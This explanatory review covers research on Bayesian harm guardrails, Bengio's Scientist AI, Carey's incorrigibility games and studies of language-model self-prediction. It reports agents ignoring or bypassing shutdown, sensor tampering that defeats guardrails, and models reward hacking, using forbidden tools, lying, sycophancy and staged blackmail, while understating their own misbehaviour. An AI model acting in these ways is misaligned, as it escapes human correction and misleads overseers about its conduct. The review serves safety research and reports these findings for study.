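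The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit. Bengio and colleagues set this limit at the average reward they expected the best arm to have. The agent prefers high rewards, so its goal conflicts with its safety. An episode lasts up to 25 steps but ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail.

With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. This happened because the set at the first step includes every theory, even the one in which all ten features count. For an arm with five features, that theory predicts an average reward of 5, above the limit of about 4, and a chance of explosion above 80%. If only two of the five features really count, the true chance is about 2%. A guardrail that rejects risks above 10% would at first allow only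 arms with two features or fewer, and more than half of all episodes have no such arm.

With α close to 1, the set shrinks to little more than the most probable theory. The guardrail then rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages the risk over all the theories.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. At loose settings, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, though above an α of about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing in this experiment. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, loose settings usually gave too low an estimate. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, so an engineer who looked only at that record would miss the failures on dangerous actions, which matter most.

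A lenient risk limit is unsafe even when the risk is known exactly. With a guardrail that used the true theory and allowed actions with a risk of up to 10%, many episodes still ended in an explosion. If an agent takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

The researchers could calculate every posterior exactly because there were only 1,024 theories. One of the researchers introduced *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, as "maths plus some toy experiments" and expected readers to ask how anyone would obtain such an oracle. For realistic theories, Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the posterior. The bound would then need a margin for the network's errors, and they don't yet know how large it should be. They also ask how to ensure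 that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit those errors.

### Harm and recorded harm

The theories have to be learned from records of harm, which can differ from the harm itself. Suppose a warehouse robot's bumper logs every collision. Two theories could predict the same observations but define harm differently, one as a collision and the other as the bumper logging a collision.

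As long as the bumper works, no observation can favour one theory over the other, even if every entry in the log is correct. If the log-based theory starts with four times the weight of the collision-based one, it still has four times the weight after a million days with a working bumper.

The theories disagree about actions that interfere with the log. If the robot disconnects its bumper and then drives into someone, the collision-based theory predicts certain harm and the log-based theory predicts none. A guardrail that takes a weighted average of the two predictions would estimate the risk at 20%. One that takes the highest estimate from the plausible set would put it at 100%, because both theories are still in the set.

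Bengio and colleagues conclude that a guardrail with a very small α could prevent the first instance of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm. But this protection may fail if someone is hurt and the log doesn't record it. The guardrail then treats the missing record as evidence against the true theory, which may eventually drop out of the set.

### When the truth has no prior weight

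All of this assumes that the prior gives the true theory some weight. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* calls this "a sufficiently broad prior". A simple case adapted from the appendix of the 2024 paper shows what can happen when the true theory has no weight.

Suppose a machine causes harm on half of its runs, but the guardrail considers only two theories, which put the risk at 25% and 75%. Each harmless run triples the odds in favour of the 25% theory, and each harmful run triples the odds in favour of the 75% theory. With α at 1%, the guardrail drops the 75% theory whenever harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by five, because the odds against it are then 243 to 1. It then reports a risk of at most 25% when the real risk is 50%. The lead of harmless over harmful runs drifts up and down at random, so with probability one this error recurs infinitely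 often.

A missing truth can also undo an agent's willingness to be switched off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had studied agents that try to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what those preferences are. They showed that such an agent has a reason to accept shutdown, because an order to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs games in which this reason disappears. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used.)

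In Carey's games, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on the person's preferences, which are type 0 or type 1 with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error in the agent's reward function, and the agent doesn't know this.

| Person's preferences | True value of the risky action | Value according to the faulty agent |
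|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Type 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty agent is uncertain about the person's preferences, but it values the risky action above the safe one either way, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and the preferences are of type 1, which causes a loss of 50 and lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Letting the person order a shutdown before the loss occurs makes no difference, because the faulty agent ignores the order.

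Carey then tries several repairs:

- The programmers hard-code the agent to stop when told to. The person can now order the safe action first and a shutdown afterwards. A working agent obeys the first order and earns 1, while a faulty one takes the risky action but stops in time. The average result is 0.9.
- If the agent can avoid the place where the shutdown order works, the hard-coding fails. The faulty agent goes around it, and the average is negative again.
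- A large reward for shutting down makes a faulty agent stop, but a working agent stops too and achieves nothing.
- The programmers can instead pay the agent, on shutdown, exactly what it expected to earn by carrying on. The result then depends on trifles. If avoiding the button costs the agent slightly, it accepts shutdown, and if avoiding the button earns it slightly more, it doesn't.

The earlier theorems don't cover these games because they assume that the agent's posterior over the person's preferences is correct. The faulty agent's posterior can't become correct, because the agent never considers that the risky action might be worth −50.

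A check on the agent's model may not catch such a fault either. Under one proposal, the agent follows orders for a trial period, and acts on its own judgement afterwards only if its model predicted the orders accurately. Carey imagines an agent that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one when it acts. The person keeps ordering the good action, and the agent predicts this single action every time, so all its predictions count as correct and it passes the trial. It then performs the bad action indefinitely.

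Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. This resembles the manufacturer's advice to put physical barriers in front of a warehouse robot. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module, but Carey leaves open how to achieve that.

### A predictor trained to match the posterior

A network trained to estimate harm might systematically understate it in pursuit of a goal of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a suitable form of training makes this very unlikely. They call their design the Scientist AI, and several of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads.

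Today's language models first learn to imitate human writing, then learn from rewards for answers people approve of. Bengio and colleagues think both stages can produce unintended goals, because a model may pick up human drives from the text or learn to seek approval. Their predictor would do neither. When asked whether a statement is true, it returns a probability.

Training starts with a step called contextualization, which separates facts from claims. For example, it is a fact that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but the claim itself is a hypothesis. The predictor treats measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and nearly everything else as a record of what someone said. Its explanation of why someone made a claim must account for whether the claim is true. This is meant to let users ask what is true instead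 of what people would say.

The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, P_n, which results from updating a broad prior on a fixed set of n records. Training minimises an error that is zero only if the predictor's answer to every question equals the posterior's. More computation brings the predictor closer to P_n, but only more or better data can bring P_n closer to the truth.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates P_n without any strategy of its own, but such a predictor can still be wrong.

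### Training that ignores consequences

A published prediction can change what it predicts, so Bengio and colleagues require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. Later observations of them can enter a future predictor's data as ordinary records, but they don't affect the current predictor.

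Bengio and colleagues make the idea precise by considering futures that share the same past and are interchangeable under the prior. Swapping such futures should make no difference to training. They prove that swapping them also leaves the posterior unchanged.

In one of their examples, a point moves one step left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. Any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability, so a predictor with a hidden goal could steer the point without being wrong. But left and right are mirror images. If a symmetrical predictor gives a 70% chance of a step to the right at position −3, it must give a 30% chance of a step to the right at position +3. To steer the point to +5, it would have to favour steps to the right at both positions, which a symmetrical predictor can't do.

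The same predictor could steer the point towards 0, because pushing towards the centre from both sides is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also say that the formal requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal rule about rewards needs more work.

When several forecasts would each come true, separate code chooses one by explicit rules that people can audit, such as picking the forecast with the lowest predicted harm.

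### The guardrail

The same separate code, the guardrail, decides whether to release an answer. The predictor estimates the probability of a harm that the designers specify, both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by at least a set amount.

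Log-odds make the rule sensitive to small risks. An increase from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.7, while an increase from 50% to 51% raises them by only 0.04. An increase from 0.01% to 1% raises them by 4.6.

This guardrail uses the predictor's overall probability, not the highest risk given by any plausible theory, so the 2024 bound doesn't apply to it. A theory with a posterior of 1% that predicts certain harm contributes only one percentage point to the estimate. That may be enough to block an answer when the harm would otherwise be very unlikely, but not when the background risk is already 20%.

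The rule also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where doing so is risky, which might include a medical emergency, need a separate analysis.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above an overall limit, compared with never answering at all. Training is partly random, so the question is how likely it is to produce such a predictor. The main theorem is

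probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To define C and R, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training error.

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- C is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

The proof is that, at any point in training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C × R, so the overall share is too, whichever bands training makes more likely. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and nobody can yet calculate either for a real system.

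The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm its users. Harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

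They offer this number only to show scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the argument for a small R depends heavily on the errors having no common cause. A single misconception, such as the belief that slow changes in a user's mood are harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of the predictors in some band had that misconception, R would be at least 1%.

Bengio and colleagues' partial answer is that training must include enough questions about safety. A predictor with a misconception about safety would then get many of those questions wrong, which would raise its training error and move it into a worse band. They accept that dangerous predictors would no longer be rare if harmful errors came mostly from changes to a predictor that have little effect on its training error.

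The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if something that guides it, such as the slope of the error, happened to correlate with danger. Bengio and colleagues expect this effect to be small because such features carry little information about any specific harm.

However, the theorem requires only that C be finite, so C could be large enough to make the bound useless. If R really were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, a C of 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would be enough. Training routinely gives a network behaviour that random settings would almost never produce. Much of that change moves the network from one band to another, which doesn't count towards C, but the theorem doesn't establish how much happens within a band.

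Bengio and colleagues suggest ways to test both claims. For R, researchers could search a narrow band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute R, but finding none wouldn't prove it. For C, they could compare predictors with the same training error and check whether the features that guide training also predict which predictors fail a stand-in test of danger.

A simpler result doesn't use C, so it holds even if C is large. With enough computation, the predictor approaches P_n, so guarded use of the predictor becomes as safe as guarded use of P_n. The result doesn't cover the predictors that training produces along the way.

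### Safe according to the posterior

Both results measure danger with P_n, the ideal posterior, not the true distribution. If the records contain no glass walls, the posterior may rate open-looking floor as safe. A predictor that gives the same rating doesn't count as dangerous for doing so, even though a robot that relies on the prediction will hit the glass.

The theorem is therefore a belief-level guarantee, which bounds the chance of getting a predictor that is dangerous according to the posterior. Concluding that people are safe also requires assuming that the posterior reflects the relevant hazards, which depends on the data. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a separate question that their theorems don't settle. The 2024 result instead bounds the real risk, provided that the true theory has some prior weight and the guardrail can compute the exact posterior.

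The argument also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if it used P_n itself. The limit on each answer doesn't ensure this, because small increases can add up. For example, 50 answers that each added 0.1 to the log-odds of harm would together raise its probability from 0.1% to about 13%. If the guardrail were inadequate with P_n, it would probably also be inadequate with predictors very close to P_n, so R could be near 1 in the band with the lowest error.

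Honest mistakes are also outside the theorem's scope. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare applies to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors, so it doesn't cover harm from a single mistake, such as approving one dangerous DNA sequence. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, lists one-off honest mistakes among the risks it doesn't cover, along with deliberate misuse and larger agents built on top of the predictor.

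Bengio and colleagues use a separate argument about accuracy to address unintentional errors. They assume that as training continues, the predictor's estimates approach the posterior probabilities on nearly all the questions people ask it during use. Cases of unjustified confidence, such as a predicted risk below 5% when the posterior probability is above 10%, therefore become rare. The predictor may still be overconfident on unusual questions.

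An agent searching for actions that the guardrail will approve may ask those unusual questions, just as a reward-seeking planner can select the actions whose risk a calibrated predictor understates. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial questions for later work.

### Beliefs that the system can't put into words

A network may represent a danger internally without reporting it. Researchers call the problem of getting it to report what it represents "eliciting latent knowledge". A network used as a guardrail might have some internal sign of glass ahead but still answer the question "Will this move cause a collision?" as if the floor were clear.

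Bengio and colleagues reply that their system has to reason partly in explicit statements. A component called the Explainer generates statements that might bear on a question, such as "there is a transparent wall ahead". The predictor gives each statement a probability, which feeds into the final answer. If the stated reasons don't support the conclusion, the probabilities are inconsistent, which training penalises.

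This covers only beliefs that the system can express in words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might hold others, and that an unwanted goal could in principle go undetected among them. They answer that such a goal would be dangerous only if it produced a coordinated pattern of wrong answers about harm, and that such a pattern is already rare under the theorem. The argument therefore doesn't require reading the network's hidden beliefs, but it depends even more on R and C.

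Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* presents the resulting guarantee as one-sided: the system may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie, so people can trust it when it is highly confident. That would be useful in a guardrail that blocks an action unless it is confident the action is safe. It would be less useful in one that approves an action unless it is confident of harm, because a harmful action would be approved if the system withheld what it knew about the harm.

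### Objections from outside

Much of the outside criticism concerns the group's 2025 proposal for a Scientist AI, which came before the theorem. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system can't learn from observation alone which events cause which. When two things occur together, either may cause the other, or something else may cause both. People usually find out which is true by intervening, and the predictor doesn't intervene.

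A commenter on the post replies that a system could start from reasonable assumptions about causes, such as that they generally precede their effects and that people usually describe them correctly. A critic answers that such a system would only collect what people already know. This objection seems too strong, because records of past experiments contain the results of other people's interventions. Bengio and colleagues also allow separate, auditable code to run searches and use tools on the predictor's behalf. The objection is more convincing for new fields, where nobody has done the experiments and the data are least likely to reveal a hazard.

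According to the post, an honest answer may also be unsafe. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might truthfully describe a plan that includes building an agent to do the work. The guardrail should withhold this answer if the predictor expects the plan to cause the specified harm. But the theorem doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor, such as when a person builds the agent anyway or asks for the plan in harmless-looking pieces.

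Another objection, from a commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 proposal, is that something equivalent to a persistent goal can arise wherever a system's world model differs from reality, even if the system has no hidden goals and never makes an inaccurate prediction. The 2026 argument only partly answers this. Training penalises mismatches between the predictor and P_n, but if P_n itself differs from reality, the predictor reproduces that difference and still counts as safe under the theorem.

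Critics also expect a system that can't explore to fall behind those that can. LawZero plans to build agents as well. In a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio says the same kind of mathematics can produce an agent whose training also provides guarantees. The published theorem covers only the predictor.

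## Can language models predict their own behaviour?

With training, language models can predict simple features of a short reply they would give, such as its second letter. They are much worse at predicting how often they would lie, break a rule or give in to pressure. Their answers to those questions mostly describe AI assistants in general and make the model look better than it is.

A developer who can't test an agent in every situation could ask it what it would do, but its forecasts may be wrong. To check how accurate such forecasts are, researchers run a model many times and record what it does. In a separate conversation, they ask it what it would do in the same situations. They then compare its forecasts with those of a source that has no access to the model, such as another model.

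The comparison is necessary because a correct forecast needn't involve self-knowledge. A model that expects to answer 2 + 2 correctly is right, but anyone could have predicted that. Privileged access is philosophers' term for a way of knowing one's own mind that isn't available to others. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. You know you are hungry without observing yourself, while others have to infer it from what you say or how you look. The paper also notes that a language model can write a sentence and then correctly report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are. This may not be privileged access, because a model told to write a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, so it may be guessing from the kind of sentence.

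### Predicting a single reply

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour. They gave a model ordinary prompts, such as the start of a sentence to complete, and recorded its replies. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the model on 30,000 hypothetical questions about how it would reply to such prompts. A question might ask for the second character of its reply, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The training questions came from six datasets and the test questions from six others, but both sets asked about the same kinds of property.

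Before this training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues also trained a second model on the same number of facts about the first, then asked both to predict the first model's behaviour.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the other model's forecasts |
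|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

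The trained models also became better at predicting how often they would give each answer, although their training data contained only the most likely answer to each question. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked for the second letter of its reply, it should say "a" 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training to predict another model cut the error only to 21.3.

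In a further test, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own replies and fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. This also changed GPT-4o's replies to other prompts, but the new training included no questions about what it would say. On prompts where its reply had changed, its predictions matched the new reply in 35.4% of cases and the old one in 21.7%. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it would have kept predicting its old replies.

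Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally compute that word, "Fuji", and then read off the "u". This would explain why the trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a reply. A model probably can't work out a whole review internally before it answers a question about it.

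The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared on a question closer to safety, which was whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama learned to predict this correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, was correct 76.5% of the time. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks where self-prediction works have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know a model's reply can run the prompt.

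### Would a near-twin do as well?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another explanation for why a model might predict its own behaviour better than another model does. Llama and GPT-4o differ in design and training data, so Llama may have the advantage in predicting Llama's behaviour only because GPT-4o is less similar to it. If so, a model almost identical to Llama would predict Llama's behaviour just as well.

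One study tested 21 openly available models for introspection, some of which differed only in their random starting point before training. For 294 pairs of sentences, the researchers calculated which sentence each model was more likely to produce, and separately asked the model which was better English. If a model can inspect itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

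They found no such effect. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but after the researchers accounted for similarity, models had no advantage in describing themselves. Even a model's answers and its own probabilities were only weakly correlated, at most 0.25 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, gave the same result.

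This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues used models that nobody had trained to predict themselves. Song and colleagues also accept that larger commercial models might do better. Settling the matter would require repeating the original comparison with a near-twin as the second model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews both studies, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. If a near-twin could make the same accurate forecast, the accuracy is no sign that the model is inspecting itself, though a developer who only needs the forecast may not mind.

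### Reports about internal states

Researchers also disagree about whether models can report their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, added it to a Claude model's activity during another conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected "thought". At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In one trial, Opus 4.1 linked the pattern for text in capitals to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. Lindsey concludes that current models have some awareness of their internal states, but calls it "highly unreliable".

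Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models detect. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't alter its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had seemed able to detect injections, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the models could answer that the prompt was responsible, they couldn't tell these trials from real injections. They may have detected only that something was odd. The researchers couldn't repeat the test on the Claude model that Lindsey used, because nobody outside Anthropic has access to it.

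They also set a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if it represents its internal states as internal states instead of merely using them. Self-simulation doesn't meet this standard, although it may give a model information that outsiders lack. Forecasting behaviour doesn't require such a strict standard, since a simulation that gives the right answer is enough. The bigger limitation is that neither simulating one reply nor noticing an odd internal state shows how often a model would break a rule over hundreds of different conversations.

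### Predicting how often a model misbehaves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested forecasts of that kind. Their nine evaluations measured:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- use of forbidden tools under pressure
- accuracy on exam questions
- sycophancy, here abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees
- reward hacking, here choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
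- breaking an airline's policy while serving a customer
- handing the customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die in staged scenarios.

They tested twelve model entries. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy test, a condition is an exam subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer in that subject. A good forecast is higher for the subjects where the rate is higher. Blandfort and Pawar measure this with a correlation, which they average over models and evaluations. A forecast that is the same for every condition scores zero.

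The researchers compared fifteen forecasting methods. They chose each method's settings using one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored every method once on a part they had set aside. The table shows eight of the results.

| What the forecast uses | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, question about the model itself | +0.04 |
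| Same description, question about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Same measured rates, read by a different model | +0.28 |
| Exact test items, question about the model itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items, question about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items, average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
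| Average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but the model under test was no better than other models at using it. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking about the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with its own behaviour and with that of other models. With the exact items, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models.

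Noisy measurements can also produce low correlations. If a model gives way in 3 of 20 trials in one subject and 4 of 20 in another, the order of the two subjects may be due to chance. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling for each model and evaluation, which is the correlation a perfect forecaster would achieve despite this noise. They dropped cases where the noise was too great. In the rest, forecasts from the exact items typically reached only 27% of the ceiling.

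Another possibility is that there was little for a model to know about itself. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling, the share of measurable variation that is specific to the model is roughly

1 − (r / c)².

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, the share is 56%. The share was only about 4% for exam accuracy, because all the models do worse on the same subjects, so poor self-prediction there means little. The share was about 97% for the airline's policy, but the models' forecasts from a description correlated at only +0.01 with their behaviour.

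Blandfort and Pawar report one result that may reflect a little self-knowledge. After they removed what other models' behaviour predicted, a model's forecasts from the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with its own behaviour. They note that some of this correlation could come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge.

### A bias towards flattering answers

Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general did change the level of their forecasts. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower on average, or 9 points lower with the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, they put their own rate higher. Their forecasts of their own harmful behaviour therefore tend to be too low, which is the unsafe direction.

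The clearest example was the use of forbidden tools under pressure. Every model predicted that it would never use them in any condition, but the actual rate of use averaged about 42% among the models in the final analysis.

More detail about the test could make the denials stronger. One Gemini model's average forecast of its own reward hacking fell from 75% to 0% once the description made clear that the test measured whether a model would pick a wrong answer for points. Replies to individual items suggest this happens because models often answer a question about "you" by stating a policy, such as "I would not", but answer a question about AI agents in general by estimating a frequency.

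Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question because it removes most of the understatement. It doesn't make individual forecasts more accurate, though. With the exact items, forecasts were off by an average of 24 percentage points for the general question and 23 for the question about the model itself. With only a description, answers to the general question overstated reward hacking by 31 points.

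The models might also be able to predict their behaviour but misreport it. Blandfort and Pawar tested for this with a survey technique for sensitive topics, in which the model gives the number of listed behaviours it would engage in but not which ones. Comparing answers for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of its rate. These estimates did not correlate with what the models did, which makes simple concealment less likely, but the researchers can't fully separate an inability to predict from deliberate misreporting.

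### Do size and training help?

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in self-reports from larger models. On the four evaluations used for this comparison, the correlation for frontier models' self-reports was 0.02 higher than for smaller models'. The 95% confidence interval, −0.12 to +0.17, leaves room for a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to give better self-reports, but the trend could easily be due to chance. Reasoning improved some forecasts made from the exact items, but it also improved forecasts about AI agents in general.

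Training a model on its own record helps more. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on data about how often they had answered "yes" to various kinds of question. The models became much better at forecasting their answers to kinds of question left out of the training. But the training also changed those answers, so a forecast that was right about the original model could be wrong about the trained one. The answers changed about five times as much in a Llama model as in a Gemma model. As with any forecast that affects what it predicts, one would stay correct only if it matched the behaviour it led to.

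The new skill was also narrow. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama 3.3 70B using Binder and colleagues' method, its accuracy in predicting single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and what it did in the behavioural evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They tentatively suggest that a model computes the start of its reply whenever it reads a prompt, so training only has to teach it to report that result, whereas no single computation contains a rate over hundreds of situations.

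### Limits of the study

The evidence is strongest for the five evaluations that don't involve long interactions, where the exact items fully define the situation. In the other four, the model sees only the opening state. The airline agent, for example, may take up to 40 steps while a simulated customer keeps pressing it to break the rules. A poor forecast may reflect the difficulty of predicting a long conversation rather than a lack of self-knowledge. The airline results also come from only seven conditions per model.

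The correlations also leave out correct denials. In nine cases, a model never misbehaved in any condition, and Blandfort and Pawar excluded these cases because there was no variation to predict. GPT-5.5, for instance, never used a forbidden tool, so its denial was accurate. The low average therefore measures only how well models that sometimes misbehave can predict the conditions in which they do so. The researchers also warn that frontier models may have behaved better because they recognised the tests.

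Blandfort and Pawar also tried generating similar scenarios and watching what the model did, instead of asking it. This worked well on the staged blackmail scenarios, with a correlation of +0.56, but the average correlation overall was only +0.14. Showing the scenario generator the exact test items didn't help. On the blackmail scenarios it made results worse, because the imitations copied the originals' format but rarely the pressure that led models to misbehave.

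### Stated values and actual choices

Developers may also ask a model what it values and expect it to act accordingly. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the stated values of 24 models with their choices. For each model, they ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by asking it to choose between two at a time. They then inferred a second ranking from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

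The result depended heavily on which answers the models could give. When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions. Mahajan and colleagues explain that this filters out weak preferences. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few clear choices remained to rank.

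An agent at work usually has to choose between actions, so the version that forces a choice in the dilemmas seems the most relevant to conduct. But even a correlation of 0.7 between two rankings isn't enough to predict which value a model will favour in a particular dilemma. Putting a model's stated ranking into its instructions didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking, and with Claude models the correlation fell.

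### Positive findings from 2026

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose products for 100 fictitious characters, for example a washing machine for "Gregor Samsa". Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, and the models saw only examples of the resulting choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models for the weights. Because the weights were random, the models could not work them out from a general idea of how AI assistants behave.

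Early in training, a model with 32 billion parameters already chose well. The weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it stated. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose well without learning to report their preferences accurately. In models that reported accurately, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more with those that mattered for reporting.

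This result meets the most important of Blandfort and Pawar's controls, though only in a narrow setting that the researchers built. It also shows that good choices don't guarantee accurate self-reports. The early and late versions of the model chose almost equally well, but only the late one could describe how it chose.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models that had no special training. On tasks such as naming a particular word of a reply before writing the reply, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021). But the comparison was with other models in general, so it doesn't resolve Song and colleagues' question about near-twins.

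In another of their tests, GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in ethical dilemmas after reasoning. These predictions matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers did. This could reflect self-knowledge, or being asked for a prediction may have led the model to consider the dilemmas more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found some support for the second explanation by looking inside a different model, which spread its attention more widely when predicting its own choice.

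### What a self-report can support as evidence

A model's self-report is evidence about its behaviour only if a model that behaved differently would probably have reported something else. The denials about forbidden tools do not meet this condition, because GPT-5.5 and the Llama models gave the same answer and only GPT-5.5's was accurate. If all models deny misbehaviour whatever they do, a denial should not change an observer's estimate of how likely a particular model is to misbehave.

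Some kinds of answer are more useful than direct self-reports. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations was more likely to lead them to misbehave, the answers correlated with behaviour at +0.22, compared with +0.04 for direct self-reports. Such comparisons can help testers decide where to look first. An admission also deserves more attention than a denial, since it goes against the usual bias. Admissions still need checking, because models that were shown the exact items overstated how often they would lie under pressure by an average of 15 percentage points.

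A model that predicts itself well on one test may not do so on the next. In the data that Blandfort and Pawar used to choose their settings, models seemed to have real self-knowledge about forbidden tools, since their answers fitted their own behaviour better than other models' by 0.21. On the conditions set aside for testing, the same models in the same evaluation showed a disadvantage of 0.11 instead. An agent at work meets new conditions all the time, and further training can also change its behaviour.

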